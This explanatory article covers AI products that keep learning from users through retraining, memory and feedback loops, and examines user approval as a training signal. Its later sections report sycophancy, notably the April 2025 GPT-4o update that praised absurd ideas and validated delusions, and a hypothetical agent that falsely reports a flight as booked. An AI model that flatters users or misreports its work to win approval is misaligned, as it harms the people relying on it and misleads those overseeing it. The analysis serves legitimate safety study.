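# Designing AI products that stay safe while they learn from their users

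## Products that keep learning after release

Many AI products keep changing after people begin to use them. A chatbot may store a note about someone's diet and apply it months later. A programming assistant may run on a model that its maker retrained last week on corrections from thousands of programmers. A *learning product* is a product whose behaviour changes after release because of how people use it, and a *locked product* is one whose AI model stays fixed between approved versions. Engineers can test a locked product's model before release and expect the results to remain accurate for that model until the next version. A learning product's test results start to become outdated on the first day of use. *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence* (Stoimenova and Price, 2020) raised this problem for designers two years before ChatGPT appeared.

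### Models, weights and training

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes how the weights begin as random numbers and how training gradually adjusts them until the model produces useful outputs.

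A model's first and largest round of training uses huge collections of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or good replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program gives them a score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This method needs no example answers to copy. When companies train on users' reactions, they base the reward on *feedback signals*, which are the reactions a product records and uses for learning, such as ratings, edits and follow-up messages.

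Once a company releases a large model, the weights normally stay fixed, so a user's praise for an answer doesn't change them. Transformer regards this as fortunate, given current methods. If every reaction altered the weights, hostile users could easily make a model racist, and well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time. Researchers call the second problem catastrophic forgetting. What a network has learned is spread across all its weights, so adjusting them for new material tends to overwrite earlier learning, which may include the training to refuse dangerous requests. Developers limit the damage by mixing earlier examples in with the new ones, or by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set.

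### How use changes a product

The way people use a product can change how it behaves later, through retraining, stored memory or standing instructions. Any such change that users encounter is an *update*, whether or not anyone announces a new version.

Retraining on pooled data is the method most like ordinary software development. A company collects records from many users, trains on them, and releases the new weights to everyone. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced such a scheme for Copilot, its programming assistant, starting on April 24, 2026. Unless individual users opt out, GitHub may train on their prompts, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around their cursor, their file names, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and reported that programmers then accepted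 more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. Users who opt out still receive the model trained on other people's data.

A vendor that has kept the earlier weights can easily reverse this kind of update by restoring them, but it loses every improvement made since. Removing one person's contribution from a trained model is very hard. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may go on benefiting from data it no longer holds, because models trained earlier have already learned from it.

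Stored memory doesn't change the model's weights. The product keeps notes in a separate database and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations, so an update can take effect in the next chat. ChatGPT has two kinds of stored memory. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while OpenAI says that details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates its selection of useful ones. A background process called "dreaming" selects these details automatically, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. As a result, ChatGPT's answers may depend on notes the user never wrote, approved or read.

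Users can delete what a product remembers about them, but OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not delete the memories taken from it. Switching off saved memory does not erase what the product has already stored, either. If a user turns off the use of chat history, however, OpenAI schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days. Some agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) also store skills, which are procedures worked out on one task for reuse on the next. A skill can become unsafe in a new setting.

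Memory usually affects one person, but companies can build it to affect many. PromptQL's *AI Tool That Learns From Team Corrections and Gets Smarter Over Time* (2026) describes the vendor's own product. In it, an employee corrects an answer, reviews a suggested entry and adds it to a wiki used by the whole team and its AI agent, so a wrong correction reaches every colleague once it is approved.

Standing instructions are the simplest way for a product to keep learning after release. The user writes a rule once ("keep answers short", "never suggest recipes with nuts") and the product adds it to every conversation. The user can read the rule, and deleting it stops it from affecting new conversations.

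| Route | Who is affected | How fast it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on pooled user data | Everyone who receives the new version | Hours to months, depending on the vendor's training cycle | The vendor restores earlier weights; removing one person's influence is very hard |
| Stored memory or skills | Usually one user, sometimes a team | From the next conversation or task | Someone deletes the entry itself; copies and logs may last some weeks |
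| Standing instructions | One user | At once | The user edits or deletes the text |

The routes also feed one another. OpenAI says it may train its general models on what consumers provide, including memories, unless they turn this off. So a note about one person's preference can become a training example for a model that serves all users.

Researchers are also working on a form of retraining that serves a single user. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a follow-up message often shows what was wrong with the answer before it. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and complains. The method runs the same model again with the complaint added to its input, and computes for each token of the original answer

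log p(token | conversation, follow-up) − log p(token | conversation).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token, given the conversation and the tokens before it. If the complaint makes a token less likely, the result is negative and training lowers that token's probability; a positive result raises it. This requires no ratings. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality, and its scores on the other benchmarks also improved. A smaller model improved more on AlpacaEval 2.0 but did somewhat worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The team also adapted models to individual preferences, using simulated users.

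### Changes that have other causes

A product's behavior can change even when it has learned nothing from its users. The most common reason is a routine update in which the vendor replaces the model for its own reasons. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and found that a newer model could break a workflow tuned to the old one. One team kept legacy models running alongside the new ones for this reason. If the vendor trained the replacement on users' data, the change also counts as retraining.

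Varied answers can also make it seem that a product has changed. The software usually picks among probable tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies a minute apart, even though the weights and the set of likely answers are the same. Sometimes results improve or worsen without an update because only the users have changed. They may phrase requests better, check less, or bring the product harder problems.

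Telling these cases apart requires a controlled comparison. Using an empty account, a tester can ask the version saved at release and the current version the same questions many times, then compare how often each kind of answer appears. A lasting difference suggests a change in the model or the vendor's settings. If the difference appears only in a particular user's account, memory or standing instructions are probably the cause. If neither comparison shows a difference, people's habits may have changed.

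The term "locked" can also be misleading. A chatbot with fixed weights and a growing memory has a locked model, but its behaviour can still change as the memory grows, so to its user it is a product that learns.

### What "safe" means over time

A product is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm in foreseeable use. The word "unacceptable" is there because almost every useful thing carries some risk. Foreseeable use includes predictable mistakes and misuse as well as the use the maker recommends. For a product that learns, it must also include what people are likely to teach it.

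Tests on a sample of situations can support the claim that one version of a product is safe at release, but they don't show that every version it may turn into will be safe for every user throughout its life. Small risks also add up across updates. If each update independently had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, a vendor that updated weekly would have about a 41% chance of introducing at least one within a year (1 − 0.99^52). The 1% is invented, and good testing would catch some faults before release, but an error rate that seems tolerable for a product updated yearly may be far too high for one updated weekly. Memory makes testing harder too, because a product that stores separate notes for each of a million users exists in roughly a million variants, most of them untested.

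Locking a model so that it stops learning can also be unsafe. A locked model repeats its errors until the company ships a new version, as the news outlet Infobae observed in May 2026, and some of those errors are hazards. Designers therefore need to let a product improve while keeping it from becoming harmful as it learns.

Two design traditions are relevant to that task. One is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to build systems that suit them. Its researchers watch people work, test interfaces with them and measure errors, so they can notice harms from misunderstanding or misplaced trust that a test of the model alone would miss.

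In participatory design, the people affected by a system help make decisions about it. The practice developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions on the computers that employers were introducing into workplaces. For a product that learns from its users, those decisions include what it should learn and from whom.

### How common learning from use is in late 2026

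The policies of nearly all the large consumer chatbots allow them to learn from their users. King and colleagues examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. They inferred this for Amazon from a notice in the chat interface. Anthropic began training by default only that autumn, when it replaced its opt-in policy with an opt-out one. Business customers' data was usually exempt. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, September 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

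A privacy policy that permits training on chats doesn't show how much the company's next model will depend on them. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard what user interactions reveal. Companies can hold the data and the legal right to use it while still relying mostly on other material. Outsiders can establish that companies have a way to learn from chats and keep expanding it.

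In the summer of 2026, Google told users that it would train on their histories from Search, Maps, Flights, Translate and other services, and people who refused lost their saved search history. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the company dropped that condition on November 30, after months of criticism. The new setting covers only future activity, and PCQuest's *Google gives users more control over how AI learns* noted that Google had not established whether it could remove earlier data from existing models.

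According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI told a group of security specialists that from November 29 it would train on their personal-account sessions in Daybreak Blue, an access tier for defensive security work, even if they had switched training off. Those sessions can reveal security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI said one reason for the change was to strengthen safeguards against misuse. After protests, it promised a separate opt-out.

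Memory has spread with less argument. King and colleagues found lasting personalisation at Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (November 2026) describes how Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. It also introduces First Person Labs, a new company that wants to personalise models further. According to OpenAI figures reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Stored notes, including mistaken ones, therefore shape answers more reliably than before.

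Businesses that build their own agents were more cautious, at least until recently. Pan and colleagues studied 20 cases between April and November 2025. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with unchanged weights, five used some form of fine-tuning, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams told the researchers that tuning took much work and that they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Probably fewer than six of the cases updated the weights based on use, because fine-tuning on a client's documents need not involve users' reactions. The sample leaned towards the Americas and is a year old, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of prevalence.

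Since then, a small industry has begun selling this kind of learning to such businesses. Trajectory, a company of 18 people, retrains open-source models on feedback from its clients' products. One client, the customer-service firm Decagon, supplies the conversations that its AI had to hand over to a human. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, Trajectory raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation in November 2026 and opened its platform to the public. Its competitors include Thinking Machines Lab, Applied Compute and Prime Intellect. On its website, *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri offers businesses specialised AIs that keep learning from real work and announces $110 million in funding.

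Most of this learning still happens in batches. Trajectory retrains weekly and hopes to update hourly or even at every interaction, while Cursor, a code editor, has shipped retrained models as often as every five hours. Some specialists object to calling weekly retraining continuous. The interval matters more for safety than the name does, because it determines how long anyone has to examine a new version before the next one replaces it.

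Research points towards shorter intervals between updates. In October 2026 Google Research published a method in which a language model alternates between a "wake" phase of use and a scheduled "sleep" phase. During sleep the model takes no input, and training moves what it picked up in use into newly added long-term weights, so that it overwrites less of what it already knew. Google has not announced a product that works this way. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* argues that if Google released one, the model's knowledge would change on a cycle that nobody outside the company could see.

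## Why a product's behaviour and its use cannot be tested apart

Asking an old and a new version of a product the same questions shows whether its answers have changed. But it leaves out the users, whose reactions produced the new version and who may now behave differently because of it. In the doctoral thesis *Designing AI systems* (Delft University of Technology), Stoimenova (2023) calls this circular relationship *behaviour-use interdependence*, meaning that the way people use an AI system heavily influences how it behaves, and vice versa. On Spotify, for example, the songs someone plays affect which songs the service suggests, and those suggestions affect what the person plays next.

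Use can quickly change a product's behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. After people sent it racist messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft took it down. Testers who had chatted politely with Tay before release would have learned little about how it would behave on Twitter.

The definition requires influence in both directions. A locked spelling checker may make people careless about spelling, but it doesn't meet the definition because their carelessness doesn't change the checker.

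Data drift is a change in the world that would have happened even without the product. When the Covid-19 pandemic changed what millions of people bought online, the sales forecasts that companies used to reorder stock became inaccurate. Stoimenova mentions this case when discussing behaviour-use interdependence, but drift describes it better because the pandemic, rather than the forecasts, changed how people shopped.

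Bias in the original data exists before anyone uses the product. Stoimenova treats it as a separate problem, giving the example of a fraud-detection model that the Dutch tax office began using in 2013. The model reproduced the institution's existing racism, and the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families, most of them from minority backgrounds.

Bias, drift and interdependence need different remedies. An audit of the training data can find bias before anyone uses the product. Monitoring can reveal drift, and retraining on recent data often repairs it. Retraining works less reliably for interdependence, because the new model changes the data again.

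Stoimenova wrote that, to her knowledge, no existing approach explicitly addressed this problem, so she developed a prototyping model for designers. But machine-learning theorists had published a mathematical account of the loop three years earlier.

### A model that shifts its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely.

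Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters (its weights) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are living with that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one example z. Repeated retraining is then

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

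The vendor releases version t, collects data while it is in use, and chooses the parameters for the next version that give the smallest average error (E) on those data. The new version produces different data, so the vendor repeats the process.

Whether this ever settles depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between data distributions as the least work it would take to reshape one heap of data into the other.
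- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from the best ones, so the data point firmly to one answer.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change a little.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single point if

ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, where ε is the sensitivity of the user data to changes in the model, β is the smoothness constant of the loss, and γ is its strong convexity constant. If εβ/γ is below 1, the distance shrinks every round, whichever model the vendor starts with. If ε reaches γ/β, or if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, retraining can fail to converge.

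In one of their examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. A traffic app could behave like this if its forecast of a jam sent every driver elsewhere, and its next forecast, based on the empty road, brought them all back.

The theorem doesn't cover chatbots, because the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its weights. In a related result, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports that retraining converges for generative models that train on their own output, as long as the share of generated material in the training data stays small enough.

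Products that act on a cutoff also fall outside the theorem, because a tiny change in a score can change what happens to a person. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to include them. The vendor keeps all its past versions and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture becomes stable, however people respond, if the training method has "no regret", meaning its average error comes to match or beat that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all the data collected so far, rather than only the latest batch, can meet that requirement. In the example that flips between 0 and 1, this retraining brings the predictions ever closer to ½.

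### Stable, optimal and safe

A model is *stable* if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that appear under it. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. A model is *optimal* if it has the smallest error when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would itself produce:

- stable: θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ*);
- optimal: θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ).

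Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and forecasts 75%, which is how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and forecasts about 83%, although the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time.

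The optimal model's forecast is further from the coin's actual probability, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A product's model could similarly reduce its error by making people more predictable. Stable and optimal models are close to each other when sensitivity is low, but both are defined only in terms of the loss, so either can be unsafe if the loss doesn't include harm to users.

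### A worked example: weekly notifications

Imagine an app that estimates how many notifications its users want each week from how many they open, and sends that number. Suppose that users would want 10 a week if they received none, and that every two they receive make them want one more. Demand is then 10 plus half the number the app last sent.

| Update | Notifications per week | Change from previous version | Change from release |
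|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 15 | +50% | +50% |
| 2 | 17.5 | +17% | +75% |
| 3 | 18.75 | +7% | +88% |
| 4 | 19.38 | +3% | +94% |
| 5 | 19.69 | +2% | +97% |

The numbers approach 20, where demand is 10 + 10 and retraining no longer changes what the app sends. The theorem's sensitivity is 0.5 here. If the app minimises the squared gap between what it sends and what people want, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges for any sensitivity below 1. With a factor of 1.2, the sequence runs 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keeps growing. A factor of 0.9 satisfies the condition, but the app settles at 100 notifications a week.

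A stable point is therefore not necessarily safe. Suppose that more than 12 notifications a week disturb people's sleep. At 20 a week, the app matches demand perfectly, so retraining changes nothing. The app would also score perfectly on an accuracy test, because the test measures demand that the app helped to create.

The table also shows how a common test can fail. An engineer who compares each version only with the one before it sees the steps shrink from 50% to 2% and may conclude, correctly, that the product is settling down, without noticing that it is settling at almost double the original number. A rule that blocked any jump above 20% would have stopped the first update. But if the app moved only a tenth of the way towards demand at each update, no step would exceed 5%, so the rule would block none of them and the app would still end up at 20. Comparing every version with the original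 release would reveal the doubling, and a fixed limit of 12 would stop it.

### Feedback loops in real recommenders

Real users are less regular than this, and researchers can rarely inspect a company's recommender (the system that chooses what each user sees). They can still measure parts of the loop with randomised experiments.

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users ran a campaign to reduce use, in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the experiment built into the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users, until one had appeared in the user's feed. An average user receives about 400 videos a day, so the change was tiny.

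Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of them had received a clip, so the effect on those who did was much larger. The researchers estimate that among people who saw a clip because of the boost, night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks after the boost ended, the treated group's night use was still 3.6% higher. Its overall use was up to 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference faded.

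Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing too little celebrity content to some people who liked it, and when they responded to the clips, it recommended more entertainment of that sort. The researchers could not observe the system's updates, so they inferred this from the feeds. Recommendations shifted towards categories that tend to appear alongside celebrity content, such as games and anime, and the shift lasted. Live streams, which this recommender doesn't rank, did not gain.

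This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. Luo and colleagues accept that the clips may have worked partly as advertising for the app. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have received a different mix without any learning. Celebrity entertainment's own share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, while that of games rose by 3.9%, which fits a little awkwardly with the learning explanation. The increase in use is much more certain than its cause. A one-week test would have detected the increase but not shown how long it lasted.

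Effects on users can also outlast the algorithm that caused them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants (Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way did not produce a matching shift back.

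Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was turned off. A vendor that restores an earlier model therefore may not restore its users' earlier habits. But turning the algorithm on or off didn't measurably change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

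### Loops that are weak or do good

Some experiments have found very little effect on what people think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the main design, participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each next video from four recommendations. One version of the site usually recommended three videos from the same political side as the video just watched and one from the opposing side. A balanced version recommended two from each side.

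The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out slower effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. Their site also used a prepared network of recommendations and did not retrain on participants' choices. The experiments therefore tested how recommendations affect people, but not how people's choices change later recommendations.

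Audits of YouTube itself have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Haroon and colleagues found the recommender created filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users. It also reports that Ledwich and Zaitsev, who studied 800 political channels, found the recommender favoured mainstream and politically neutral content over radical material. In another experiment, which Liu and colleagues cite, automated accounts with extremist viewing histories switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier history. A feedback loop has little chance to build up when earlier viewing loses its influence this quickly. With a factor of 0.1, the notification app would settle at about 11 a week.

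A loop can also be a product's purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. The districts want the prediction to change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin in which the chance of graduating jumps for students whose scores fall below the cutoff for help.

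When the help works, the model becomes harder to retrain. A student who was flagged as at risk, received help and graduated looks like a false alarm in the data. A model retrained on such cases without a record of who received help could learn to classify similar students as not at risk, and the school might then withdraw the help that worked.

### When two versions learn from the same data

Vendors usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, in which each version serves a random group of users. The test includes people's reactions, but if both versions retrain on a shared pool of data while it runs, each also learns from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the error this causes symbiosis bias. Suppose version A tries out new videos and version B repeats known favourites.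 B benefits from A's discoveries without taking the risks, so it performs better in the test than it would if everyone received it.

Brennan and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, simulated 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary A/B test exaggerated the rate at which users took up recommendations almost tenfold. The team also examined a test in which some countries got a version of a large commercial recommender that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old version, engagement with new content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with viewing in the test countries. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation falls short of rigorous proof.

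The same leak can hide a harm. If one version's users teach the shared model to send more notifications, the comparison group will also receive more, and the difference between the groups will shrink. This is partly why Luo and colleagues consider their estimates conservative.

Vendors can reduce the bias by training each version only on its own users' data. Each model then has less data to learn from and may perform worse than it would after full release, and the loss may be larger for one version than for the other. Vendors can also assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to one version or the other. This avoids the shortage of data, but it gives less precise estimates and reduces the bias only to the extent that the clusters are separate.

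Even with better A/B tests, developers still have to decide what to measure. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists as an open question how to define and measure safety when people and AI systems adapt to each other. It also notes that health care developers lack statistical tools for retraining a model as new patient data arrive while keeping the evaluation rigorous.

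## User approval as a training signal

Companies can measure user approval cheaply because people rate answers, keep or delete the code an assistant writes, and complain when it misunderstands them, all without being paid. Training on these reactions usually makes a product more popular, but it makes the product safer only where people's approval depends on what is good for them and for others. How much it depends on this varies a great deal from one use to another.

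### From a reaction to a reward

A company first chooses which reactions to record and converts each one into a label such as "liked" or "disliked". It then needs a way to score outputs that no user has seen.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot using the hearts that users can attach to its messages. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team assembled a million responses, 10% of which had one. On these it trained a reward model, a smaller language model that estimates the probability that the last response in a conversation will earn a heart. The chatbot's model then generated four answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the answer that scored highest.

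Training needs far more scores than people will give, so the reward model scores responses in their place. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score tracked the change in hearts during live tests (a correlation of 0.95). But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom send hearts when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward.

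Follow-up messages need interpretation before they can serve as labels. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team had a language model judge 535,737 exchanges between users and coding agents. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users who get what they wanted generally go straight to their next request.

The team trained on these labels with a version of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which needs no separate reward model. For each labelled answer, KTO computes

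r = log p_new(answer) − log p_old(answer),

where p_new is the probability under the model in training and p_old the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Training raises r for answers that users liked and lowers it for answers they disliked, pushing hardest where r is near the average. On an internal test of software engineering, the model solved 28.1% of tasks, against 14.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Simply ignoring the disliked answers made the model worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, which suggests that even failed attempts contain something useful.

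User feedback is harder to interpret in casual chat than in programming. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the feedback in 109 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do the same. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Training on the content of users' complaints improved answers to short test questions but not to long, complex ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi also found that people tended to praise a model when it went along with an improper request.

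Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model without labels by having it reassess its answer in light of the user's next message. If that message changes the subject, the probabilities the model assigns to its answer barely change, so it learns almost nothing. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the user's hidden reward, meaning whatever that person wants from an answer. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original.

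| Feedback signal | How it becomes a reward | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumb or heart | A reward model learns to predict it, or KTO uses it directly | Few people rate, and many reward a pleasant tone |
| Kept edit | Software checks whether the suggested code is still there later | People keep code whose flaws they haven't noticed |
| Follow-up message | A judge model labels it, or the model rereads its own answer | Most messages are neutral, and some praise harmful answers |

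### What approval leaves out

A rating records what one person thought at one moment. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job, they may give it a thumbs-up that evening and run out of money months later. The company could wait and ask again, but by then the person has had many other conversations and the company has trained several new versions of the chatbot.

People also can't judge what they don't see. An AI agent that books flights sends commands to a booking system and then reports back in a message. If the user sees only the message, a false report of success can earn the same approval as a real booking, at least until the user discovers that the flight wasn't booked.

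User ratings are even less likely to reflect harm to others, because the people affected usually can't rate the response. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle a quarrel with their partner can rate its answer, while the partner may never learn about the conversation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models which found that, in 48% of cases, they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The comparison also found that the data used to teach models people's preferences rewarded this sort of behaviour. Two people in the same quarrel could therefore each get a chatbot's support, and both might rate it highly.

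### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user approval as a reward began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains such models with several rewards at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

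An invented example shows how a small shift in weights could do this. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward and quality the rest, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. The order switches at about 29%, so a company could raise the weight several times without changing which answer ranks first, until one more increase reverses the order.

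OpenAI's checks before release mostly gave good results, including its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. The safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

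Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of the new version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, and that their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. In both accounts, managers were warned about the model but gave more weight to the favourable user data.

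The rollout finished on April 25, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a more worrying case, where a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

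Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems with behaviour, including hallucination (making things up), deception and personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

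After the rollback, OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It didn't replace GPT-4o as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

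How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward is uncertain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared two kinds of data used to train open models: example answers for the model to copy, and records of which answers people or other models preferred. The preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers. A company that removed every thumbs-up from its training might therefore still produce a sycophantic model.

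### What more weight on approval does

Meta's experiment gives cleaner evidence, because Han and colleagues compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much training rewarded predicted hearts. Training weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
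|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

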